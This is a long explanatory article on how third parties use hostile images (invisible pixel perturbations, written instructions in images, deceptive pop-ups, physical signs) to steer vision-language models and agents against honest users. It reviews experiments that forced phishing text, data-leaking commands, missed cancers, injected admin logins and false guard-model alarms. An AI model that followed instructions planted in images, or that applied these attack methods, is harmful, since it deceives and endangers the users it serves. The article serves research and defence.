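# Should the safety alignment of vision-language models include defences against hostile images from third parties?

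## How can a stranger's image attack a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use these models to describe photographs, read receipts and charts and, increasingly, operate a web browser for them. Many of the images come from strangers, people who are neither the user nor the company behind the model. A stranger can prepare an image so that it changes what the model does.

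Suppose a user finds a photo on a website and asks a vision-language model to describe it. The photo's owner has changed its pixels by amounts too small to see, which makes the model answer with a link to a phishing page, a fake site that collects passwords. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) got an openly available model to give answers of this kind.

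### From pixels to an answer

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. The vision encoder is the part of the model that takes in this grid. In the common design, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates every vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of fur can also reflect that the fur belongs to a dog. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages over neighbouring patches to produce 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

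A small extra network, the projection, converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. This step can be surprisingly simple. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, trained only the projection, left the encoder and the language model as they were, and got models that write reasonable captions. The converted image vectors and the vectors for the user's words then enter the language model as one sequence. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to an image x is therefore a product:

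p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The user's text also belongs after each bar, but the formula omits it for brevity. OpenFlamingo, the model that Schlarmann and Hein attacked, differs slightly in that the image vectors stay outside the word sequence, and extra layers in the language model use them at each step.

Both designs turn pixels into an answer through arithmetic on continuous numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can therefore compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes a chosen answer more probable. An attacker can use the result, called the gradient, to decide how to alter the image. Text gives an attacker less room because words come in whole units and can't be changed by a fraction of a percent.

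### No built-in mark of who wrote what

Once the image vectors are in the sequence, they are the same kind of object as the vectors for the user's question. Krojer and colleagues compared image vectors inside 15 models with vectors that the same language models compute for words in written captions. Another AI model rated the closest words as fitting the picture for 68% of the image vectors, averaged over models and layers. For instance, the vector for a patch showing a tall building was close to the vector for "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. So the language model processes much of an image in a form close to language, which makes it less surprising that an image can steer an answer as words do.

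Developers wrap the operator's instructions, the user's message and material from outside in different tags, and train the model to give the outside material no authority. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the input. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much influence the tags have. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input, to recognise which tag surrounds a passage. Then they put a whole conversation inside tags that marked all of it as the user's words. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe still assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning label and 2% to the user label. When the researchers reworded forged reasoning used in attacks to remove its typical style but kept the argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61%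 to 10%.

Those experiments used only text, and results for images may differ somewhat. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeat-After-Me* that writing in an image does not easily override a clear request from the user. They suggest that models are trained less to follow instructions in images than in text, and so may treat writing in a picture as data rather than instructions. If they are right, this resistance is a useful side effect of training, but their own attack often overcame it.

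Nothing in the architecture guarantees that instructions stay separate from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible as long as the two share one vector space and no outside mechanism keeps them apart. The theorem does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as good practice but not a hard security boundary.

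### The parties, and how this differs from jailbreaking

The developer trains the model. The operator builds a product on it, writes its standing instructions and decides which tools it may use. One company often does both. The user makes the request. A third party is anyone else whose content the model reads, such as the owner of a web page, an advertiser on that page or the sender of an e-mail. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumption that the third party controls the image but cannot change the user's question, the operator's instructions or the model.

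Most public discussion of attacks on AI models concerns jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model give output it was trained to refuse. A jailbreaking user knows what is going on and gets what they wanted, and any harm mostly falls on other people. In the phishing case, the user is the one deceived and harmed. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define a jailbreak as an attack by the model's primary user, and point out that when a third party plants instructions in outside material, the primary user is often the victim.

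A model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it meets a hostile image, it should answer the user's question as if the manipulation were not there, as Nguyen and colleagues observe. Refusing would leave an honest user without help. The image can also force output that looks harmless, such as an advertisement or a web link, which a filter for dangerous content would not catch.

A third party's task also differs from that of a jailbreaking user. The user makes the harmful request, so the image doesn't have to override a legitimate one and can look as strange as the user likes. But a third party has to override the user's legitimate request, often without the user noticing anything odd in the image. Schlarmann and Hein kept their changes to images very small for that reason, while jailbreak research from the same period allowed much larger ones.

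The techniques still overlap. A third party can use an image to jailbreak a model when the user never wanted it, so that the user gets abusive text in reply to an innocent question. Which case it is depends on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. Early research more often treated users as the attackers. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tabulated fourteen attacks, of which ten came from the user, three came from a third party, and one could come from either.

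### Three kinds of hostile image

A hostile image is one that a third party has made or altered to steer a model against its user's interest. The photo in the opening example carries an adversarial perturbation, a computed change to the pixel values that alters the model's output and is often too small to see. The attacker normally needs the weights of the target model, or of a similar enough model, to compute the perturbation.

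An attacker can also write on the picture, instructing the model to do something other than what the user asked. Vision-language models read text in images well because users want them to read documents and signs. The text may be large and plain, or faint enough for a person to overlook. The attacker needs no mathematics or access to the model's weights. This is usually called visual prompt injection, which means placing content in an image so that the model follows the third party's instruction instead of the user's. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from attacks that alter pixels, but Nguyen and colleagues also apply the term to pixel changes that force a chosen answer.

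The remaining kind is deceptive page elements, which matter most for agents (models that act through tools such as a browser, e-mail or files). Many agents work from screenshots, so a false button or a pop-up becomes part of the image that the model reads. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested agents built on five leading models of the time against pop-ups that experienced people would recognise and ignore. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The attacker did not need access to the model's weights, but by default knew the user's request and worded the pop-up to match. When the pop-up instead used a generic virus warning or a guess at the request, the success rate fell by 61% in relative terms. These conditions are closer to those of an advertiser who knows nothing about the visitor.

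Those models are old now, but in *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe current web agents as still vulnerable to deceptive interface elements, and they built 1,407 test scenarios around the problem. A page can also mislead an agent without a false button or an instruction. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) presents a test that swaps a fair chart of the evidence for a misleading one and keeps the task and available actions the same.

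For both written instructions and deceptive elements, then, the attacker needs little more than a place where the model will look.

### Why tiny changes add up

The least intuitive of these attacks alters pixels in a way that no one can see but that can still change the model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why this is possible. A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score.

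The attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε: the most that any pixel value may change, as a fraction of the 0–255 scale. A budget of 4/255 means that no value moves by more than four steps. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

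ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of input values).

A 224×224-pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average weight has size 0.01, and each value moves by one step of 1/255, the score moves by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If a classifier turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, that shift can raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

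The size of the shift depends mostly on the direction of each change. If the attacker moved each value up or down by the same 1/255 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights all of size 0.01 the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why a computed perturbation can do harm when random noise of the same size does not. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of inputs. An image of 896×896 pixels has sixteen times as many values, so with weights of the same average size the worst-case shift would be sixteen times as large, even though no pixel would change more than before.

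Real vision-language models are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. A one-step attack based on that idea made one of their networks misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, though with a far larger budget of 0.25. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that the networks it examined were markedly less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which goes against the assumption behind this explanation. The calculation above still shows how many invisible changes can combine into a large one, but it can't be used to predict how a particular image will affect a particular model. In practice, attackers take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat, often hundreds or thousands of times.

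### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, as anyone can with a model whose weights are free to download. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as is normal with a commercial model. Attacks can also transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model works on another, so an attacker may compute a perturbation on an open model and try it on a closed one.

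In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If an operator blurs every image before the model reads it, an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that still works after blurring. Tests without such attackers have been unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

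The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only when the exact target text appeared in the output. For one group of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues accepted an answer that reproduced at least 80% of the target's words in order, but for forced tool calls they required the attacker's exact arguments. The pop-up experiments measured success per step, so their 86% is the share of steps in which the model clicked, not the share of tasks that failed. Equal percentages from different studies can therefore reflect quite different levels of danger to the user.

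## What is the argument for defending honest users?

In August 2023, Schlarmann and Hein asked whether altered images could harm honest users of a vision-language model. They thought this question as important as whether malicious users could jailbreak a model. After attacking one openly available model, they concluded that countermeasures "should be used by any deployed multi-modal foundation model". These are large general-purpose models that take more than one type of input, including vision-language models.

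### How the claim differed from jailbreak research

Researchers had published several image attacks earlier that summer, most of them jailbreaks. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) computed an image that made a model more likely to produce 66 insulting sentences. With this image attached, the model often complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, including some unrelated to those sentences. In their main example they changed a photo of a panda by up to 16/255 per pixel value, and in other runs they did not limit the change.

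Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, wanted to know how badly an aligned model could behave, whoever the attacker was. Starting from images of random noise, they got three open models to produce chosen toxic phrases in every attempt. They also distinguished malicious users from malicious third parties, and noted that an honest user might copy hostile material into a model. The idea of the honest user as victim therefore predates Schlarmann and Hein's paper.

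Schlarmann and Hein built their experiment around the honest user. They changed ordinary photos too little for most people to notice, and chose target sentences for the model to produce that could hurt the person asking. One target, "Please reset your password", is dangerous only because the user may take it for honest advice.

### The argument in five premises

Schlarmann and Hein did not set out their argument step by step, so the five premises below are a reconstruction of what their conclusion needs. The names given to the premises are not theirs either.

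1. Exposure: deployed vision-language models read images from third parties.
2. Control: the maker of such an image can use it to steer the model's output.
3. Harm: steered output hurts people.
4. Gap: existing alignment training does not prevent this.
5. Remedy: countermeasures exist that are worth their cost.

If all five hold for every deployed model, then every deployed model should have countermeasures.

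The experiment tested only control. For exposure and harm, Schlarmann and Hein gave hypothetical examples. A blind person might rely on a model to describe their surroundings, or a news outlet might use one to write articles from pictures, and in both cases people might trust the output without checking it. These examples are plausible, and a blind user in particular may have no easy way to compare the description with the picture. But Schlarmann and Hein did not report any case in which such an attack had hurt someone.

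The remedy premise had the least support. Schlarmann and Hein called on researchers to develop ways to make models more robust, which suggests that they did not think the problem was solved. If no countermeasure works well enough, the other four premises can't justify installing one, though they may still justify more research or keeping a model away from untrusted images.

A rough cost-benefit formula shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose a system reads N hostile images a year with its usual alignment training in place. A share s of them succeed, each success does harm worth h on average, and a countermeasure would prevent a fraction r of the successes at a yearly cost of c, which includes any loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The countermeasure is worth having if

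N × s × h × r > c.

Exposure is about N, control and gap are about s, harm is about h, and remedy is about r and c. Because the left side is a product, a very high value for one factor can't make up for another that is close to zero. A model that only inspects a factory's photos of its own products receives almost no hostile images, so it may not need a defence even if every attack on it would succeed. This is a problem for the word "any" in Schlarmann and Hein's conclusion. The developer of a freely downloadable model can't know where others will use it, so one could argue that the developer should assume it will receive strangers' images. That is a reasonable argument for protection by default, but it doesn't show that every deployment needs protection.

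### The experiment on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo 9B, which has about nine billion parameters, with white-box access to the whole model. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an open reproduction of Flamingo, a vision-language model that DeepMind had kept closed. OpenFlamingo 9B joins a language model called MPT-7B to the vision encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

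In the targeted attack, the attacker picks a sentence and searches for an altered image that makes the model as likely as possible to produce it:

maximise over x̃:  log p(ŷ₁ | t, x̃) + log p(ŷ₂ | ŷ₁, t, x̃) + … + log p(ŷₘ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ₋₁, t, x̃)

subject to:  |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the altered image, and t is the accompanying text. The target sentence consists of the tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₘ. All pixel values, including the altered ones, must stay between 0 and 1. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product from the previous section, so the same image maximises both, but computing the sum introduces less rounding error.

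In the untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong. The formula now contains a correct caption, with tokens y₁ to yₖ, and the attacker makes it as unlikely as possible:

minimise over x̃:  log p(y₁ | t, x̃) + log p(y₂ | y₁, t, x̃) + … + log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, t, x̃)

The limit on the pixel changes stays the same. Schlarmann and Hein used two perturbation budgets, 1/255 and 4/255.

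The main results are for the zero-shot setting, in which the model gets no example images before the task. With a budget of 1/255, the attack made the model write "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of the images. With a budget of 4/255, it worked for every image. The attack was less successful with a longer sentence containing false information about vaccines, which the model wrote for 4.0% of the images at the smaller budget and 83.8% at the larger one.

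One likely reason for the difference is that the attack must get every token of the target right. If it got each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a four-token sentence correctly about 66% of the time and a twenty-token sentence only about 12% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but longer messages still give the model more chances to deviate. Third parties therefore have an advantage when their message is short, and many harmful messages, such as web addresses, are short.

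For the untargeted attack, Schlarmann and Hein used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos with captions written by people. They scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which compares them with the human ones and gives more weight to distinctive words. OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on unaltered photos, while the best specialised system that Gao and colleagues listed at the time scored about 155. The attack reduced OpenFlamingo's score to 9.59 with a budget of 1/255 and to 1.69 with 4/255. The score at the larger budget was lower than the score of about 3 that Schlarmann and Hein got when they shuffled captions so that each one belonged to a different photo.

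The attacks also sharply reduced the model's accuracy on questions about images, including those in VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people. Giving the model four worked examples beforehand helped slightly with captions and hardly at all with questions. Even when Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes, the caption score fell to 24.99 at the smaller budget and 3.65 at the larger.

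The targeted results matter more for the argument because an attacker who can choose the model's sentence can choose one that serves their purpose. A wrong caption may be only a nuisance, and Liu and colleagues class wrong answers without harmful content as a problem of robustness rather than safety.

### More steps make a stronger attack

An attack like this improves the image step by step, each time bringing any pixel value that has moved too far back within the budget. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps for the password images in their test of partial changes. If the attacker keeps the best image found so far, more steps can raise the success rate but not lower it. Extra steps probably help most when the budget is small, because fewer images within it will work and the search takes longer to find one.

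For this reason, the 4.0% for the vaccine sentence covers only the images that one search of limited length found a way to alter. The other 96% were not necessarily safe, since a longer search might have altered some of them. The additional steps take some computing time, but the attacker runs them only once for each image, before anyone sees it, and a single image can reach many users. The attacker can also test the results privately and publish only the images that work, so even a modest success rate across images may be enough.

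### Did alignment training fail?

The experiment could not answer this question because OpenFlamingo had hardly any alignment training that could fail. Gao and colleagues write that their models "have not undergone safety-focused fine-tuning", and the 9B version uses plain MPT-7B, which has no additional training to follow instructions. The experiment supports the control premise but provides no direct evidence for the gap premise.

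Better evidence came from jailbreak research. Carlini and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open language model trained to avoid toxic output. Automated attacks that could insert up to thirty tokens of text made it produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of attempts. They then used images to attack MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two vision-language models built on Vicuna. These attacks succeeded every time, including against a version of MiniGPT-4 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method.

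The comparison is imperfect. Carlini and colleagues showed that the text attacks of the time often missed solutions known to exist, so the 8% may reflect weak attacks more than a robust model. They also set no tight limit on how much the images could change, although the resulting changes were fairly small. Still, training that seemed to work against text attacks gave no protection against computed images. Carlini and colleagues argued that the alignment techniques of the time did not specifically account for inputs that an attacker had optimised and were therefore unlikely to remove the risk.

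### Instructions hidden in images and sounds

In July 2023, a month before Schlarmann and Hein's paper, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) described an attack on honest users in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They pointed out that cutting a model off from the internet doesn't protect it, because the user may upload the hostile file. For instance, a recruiter might ask a chatbot about the photo in a job application. This strengthens the exposure premise, because a model doesn't need to browse the web to receive a stranger's image.

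They attacked the seven-billion-parameter versions of two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing the instruction on the image did not work, which they thought might depend on how well a model had learned to read text in pictures. They also tried and failed to find an image whose vector matched that of a written instruction, because the image encoder and the text part of the model produce vectors that are too different. They succeeded by computing a perturbation that forced a chosen first reply, much as Schlarmann and Hein did.

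This gave them two attacks. In one, the model output the attacker's message, such as a phishing text. In the other, which they called dialog poisoning, the forced reply contained an instruction, phrased as though the model had decided to follow it. Chatbots process the whole conversation again before each new answer, so the model tended to follow the instruction in its own earlier reply. One image made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation. The models could still answer questions about what the picture showed, which makes a user less likely to give up on the conversation.

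Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented these as proofs of concept. They reported no success rates, set no limit on the size of the perturbation, and acknowledged that the user could see the instruction in the model's first reply. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) later criticised the examples as "without systematic evaluation" and the attack as not stealthy. Schlarmann and Hein ran a narrower experiment, attacking one model through images alone, but they measured how often the attack worked under a given perturbation limit.

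### One image for many requests

Both attacks were limited because the attacker needed a good idea of what the user would ask. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, first posted in September 2023, tried to remove this limitation. They optimised each image over a large set of user requests (52,000 for most attacks). For the attack that forced a fixed sentence, they tested the image on 1,000 requests held back from the optimisation. They counted an answer as a success only if it matched the target exactly, apart from blank space at either end.

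Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a safety-trained language model from Meta. The safety training makes this version of LLaVA a better test of the gap premise than OpenFlamingo, though still an imperfect one. It complied with 4% of harmful requests even when the photo was unaltered, and they suspected that the later training on images had undone some of the safety training.

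The tests covered several attacks that a third party could use. One forced the model to output a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious website. Another made it write a command that would e-mail the user's words to the attacker. A third made it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when asked indirect questions such as which river runs past it. The table compares these attacks' success rates with those of Schlarmann and Hein.

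| Budget | Schlarmann and Hein: password sentence | Schlarmann and Hein: vaccine sentence | Bailey and colleagues: fixed sentence | Bailey and colleagues: leak the user's words | Bailey and colleagues: false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.66% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 83.8% | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | not tested | not tested | 99% | 73% | 5% |
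| 32/255 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 96% | 40% |

At 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein could force the password sentence about half the time, while Bailey and colleagues could not force theirs at all. The models and sentences differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Bailey and colleagues also attempted a harder task, because one image had to work for any request. This added difficulty hardly seemed to matter at 4/255.

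Forcing a model to output a particular sentence is much easier than changing what it treats as true across a whole conversation. Even with no limit on the changes to the image, the model's answers were consistent with the false fact for only 85% of the questions, compared with 100% when the researchers gave it the instruction as text. When the changes were small enough that a person would be unlikely to notice them, the attack almost always failed. For 2023-era models, altered images that produce links, adverts and commands are therefore a greater concern than those meant to create elaborate false beliefs.

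Bailey and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only part of what the model sees, such as one picture on a web page in a screenshot. If the picture always appeared in the same place, a square covering 7% of the image was enough to make the model produce the fixed sentence 95% of the time. If its position varied, the picture had to cover about half of the image to reach 98%, so the attack would be much harder for someone who can't predict the page layout.

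### What the experiments left unshown

All three groups needed the weights of the model they attacked. Schlarmann and Hein did not show that their attack worked on closed models, which many people use. When Bailey and colleagues tried their images on a different open model, none succeeded. An image they optimised on two models at once worked on both (99.8% and 80.6%), but not on a third. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that perturbations computed on open models never achieved their goal on the commercial models tested, although readable text in images sometimes did.

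There are two replies to this objection. The first, from Bailey and colleagues, is that many products run on open models. Other groups had already built two assistants on OpenFlamingo when Gao and colleagues described the model. The second is that an attacker may not need access to the whole model. *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) demonstrated a jailbreak that required access only to the vision encoder, and many models share the same few encoders. These replies defend the argument for some deployed models, but not for all of them.

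Another limit is what users do after they upload an image. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) again studied attacks on honest users and criticised the assumptions of early attacks, including their own. Such an attack either makes the model give the target answer to unrelated questions, which looks suspicious, or needs the user to type a particular request right after uploading the image. When they adapted their 2023 method to a current open model, it failed almost completely after the first turn, so it was less practical than its success rates suggested. Their new attack stays hidden until the user brings up a chosen subject, such as which shares to buy, and it sometimes still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns. It uses a larger budget of 8/255 and still requires the weights of the target or of the open model it is built on.

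No one delivered a hostile image to a real user in these experiments either. The researchers fed their images directly to the models, whereas a website might first shrink or compress a picture and so damage the perturbation. The e-mail command in Bailey and colleagues' study was text that a hypothetical assistant would have carried out, and no private message left anyone's account. The experiments also did not measure whether people would believe the forced answers. The four human participants in the 2026 study judged only whether an answer contained the attacker's message and whether the model's other answers were helpful.

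Schlarmann and Hein tested no defence in 2023, so their work does not show how well one would work or what drawbacks it would have. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) later presented a more resistant vision encoder from Hein's group. Bailey and colleagues briefly tested two simple defences, adding random noise to the image and compressing it as a JPEG. Hostile images with larger changes held up better against the noise, and patches that worked in any position survived a good deal of both, even though the researchers had not designed them to.

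Bailey and colleagues were also pessimistic about better defences, because progress in image classification had been slow. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small pictures, the best accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. They wrote that if vision-language models proved as hard to protect, the problem could remain unsolved for years.

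## How do hostile images reach users, and what harm do they do?

Schlarmann and Hein supported the exposure and harm premises with imagined cases. Since then, researchers have measured several kinds of harm in experiments, and security teams have searched the web for real attacks. The experiments support the harm premise much more strongly than the searches do.

### Where the images come from

For each route, it matters who controls the image and whether a person sees it before the model processes it. Human review is only a partial safeguard because few people would notice faint text or a small adversarial perturbation, though most would notice a large written instruction.

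The owner of a web page controls most of its images, advertisers supply others, and many sites let visitors upload their own. A browsing agent opens pages that its user may never see, whereas a user who pastes a picture into a chatbot has normally seen it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a monthly web archive, for written instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed 12,075. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, people posting job adverts or listings on someone else's site had placed 17.6%, and commenters and other users had placed 1.8%. If hostile images follow the same pattern, checking visitors' uploads would catch only a small share of them.

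The sender of a shared document controls the images in it. Chen and colleagues point out that agents now read receipts, forms and document images, and someone who hands an agent a folder of receipts is unlikely to study each one first. Developers have even less chance to check the images in a code repository, because they only name the repository and the coding agent fetches its files. The repository's owner and anyone whose contributions the owner accepts control those images.

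*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* describes an attacker who plants an altered picture in a personal message or social media post. The victim looks at the picture, notices nothing wrong, and asks a model about it. In a group chat, where any member can post a picture, an assistant that summarises the chat automatically may process the picture before any other member sees it.

Hospitals receive many scans from outside imaging practices. According to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), these arrive on unprotected discs or through servers with varying levels of protection, so anyone with access to a scan on the way could alter it. A malicious browser extension could also change what a clinician sends to an outside model. A clinician will often look at the scan too, but perhaps only after the model has described it.

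When a model takes its images from a camera, an attacker doesn't need to handle any file. Anyone who can put up a poster or leave a whiteboard in a room controls part of the image. A sighted person wearing camera glasses can see the poster too, but a blind wearer can't, and a robot may have no one with it.

Some people alter images for defensible reasons. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, computed perturbations that protect the privacy of a photo's owner. Models refused more than 90% of harmful questions about the altered photos but still answered more than 90% of legitimate ones. A countermeasure that restored a model's normal answers to every altered image would also remove this protection.

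### False or slanted answers

The attacks of 2023 forced models to produce sentences that often had nothing to do with the user's question. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* describes an attack that makes the model give answers that fit the question but also serve the attacker. For each of 15 photos, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and a set of answers with the desired slant. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to compute a perturbation and the other 60% to test it. The twelve aims ranged from a positive tone or answers in French to political bias, spam and a link chosen by the attacker.

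On three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the altered photos produced spam for a cryptocurrency scheme in 33% to 51% of answers and the attacker's link in 22% to 31%. Written requests for the same output were less effective, producing spam in 1% to 36% of answers and links in 1% to 11%. ChatGPT rated about 96% of the answers under attack as relevant to the question and the picture. A user would therefore have less reason to be suspicious than if the model had ignored the question, although an investment tip at the end of a description of a dog might still seem odd.

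Subtler slants were less reliable. Images meant to make LLaVA's answers negative produced negative answers 5% of the time, compared with 3% for unaltered photos. The perturbation budget was also large, at 32/255. When the researchers halved it, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for unaltered photos in the main test. Images computed on MiniGPT-4 did not make the commercial model GPT-4o more positive, and they raised its share of negative answers only from 5% to 6%. The study shows that an attacker with access to a model's weights can insert advertising and links into plausible answers, but its evidence for subtle propaganda is weaker.

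### Wrong clinical readings

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether a written instruction could make a model miss cancer. They used images from 18 patients, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. Every image showed a lesion that looked highly suspicious and was confirmed to be malignant. The instruction told the model to describe the organ but call it healthy. The table gives the results of 594 attacks on four leading models of the time.

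| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks needed no access to the models' weights. But the right-hand column combines three placements of the instruction: in the text sent with the image, on the image itself, and on another image shown just before it. The first does not involve a hostile image, and the third did less harm than the other two.

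Faint lettering, which a clinician could easily miss, worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the other two models tested. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions with bold lettering and 14% with faint lettering, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% with bold and 33% with faint.

Even without an attacker, the models missed between 17% and 41% of conspicuous cancers, so a hospital had good reason not to rely on them. The study therefore provides limited evidence of danger to patients at the time. More accurate models could make the same attack more dangerous, because clinicians would have less reason to check each answer. Clusmann and colleagues name blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyberwarfare as possible attackers. They recommend that human experts double-check highly critical decisions.

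### Malicious code and actions

A hostile image can cause harm through the code a model writes, even if the user reads nothing false. The trade news site IT-Online reported a finding by the security company DeepKeep, which calls the attack InkJect. DeepKeep placed an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer pointed a model to that repository and asked it to add a simple information page to a website, the model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which could have let an attacker take control of the site.

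DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. The text in the image was nearly invisible to people, and skewing it defeated scanners that look for words in pictures, though the models could still read it. These models are much newer than those in the medical study, and the attack again did not require access to the models' weights.

DeepKeep's finding is good evidence that the attack is possible on recent models. However, DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the threat, and IT-Online reports no success rates, so it is unclear whether the login appeared in most attempts or only a few. A developer who reviewed the changes might notice an entire login system that nobody had requested, though a smaller change would be harder to spot.

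### Refusal of harmless requests

Many services put a guard model in front of the main model to screen what users send. An attacker can harm honest users by making the guard model raise false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical competitor who uploads slightly altered photos of pets and landscapes to public image sites. People download the photos and use them in ordinary requests, and the service rejects the requests.

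The researchers computed perturbations that moved the vector for a harmless photo towards the vectors for many violent or sexual images. They also optimised each photo over sample requests so that the guard model would output "unsafe". They tested 100 photos from each of two standard collections with requests they had not used in the optimisation. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model, and between 76% and 86% across all four guard models. The same guards almost never flagged unaltered photos as unsafe.

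The attacker could also choose which violation a photo was flagged for. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the harmless photos as violent crime when the researchers targeted that category. A single refusal is a small harm because the user can try another picture, but the harm would be more serious if the service suspended accounts over repeated violations.

The attack requires the weights of the specific guard model it targets. When the researchers tried their images on a different guard model, only 0.7% to 3.7% worked. A service is therefore fairly safe from this version of the attack if its guard model is secret, but not if the model is freely downloadable. The result also complicates the case for filters as a remedy, since a filter added to protect honest users can give third parties a new way to obstruct them.

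### Misdirection in the physical world

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, wrote instructions on objects such as whiteboards and placed them where a camera would see them. A vision-language model helped the attacker choose the position by suggesting places and judging whether the object would look natural there. Li and Chen counted an attack as successful if the target model obeyed the text or misunderstood the scene because of it, but not if it merely reported what the text said.

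In virtual offices, homes and streets, the attack succeeded 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the camera's path. Even when the model was told to ignore any instructions in the image, the attack succeeded 43% to 49% of the time. The researchers also photographed real objects in three kinds of place and assembled 216 frames. These include copies with added blur, cropping or changed brightness, so they show far fewer than 216 separate scenes. The attack worked on 55.8% of the frames with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

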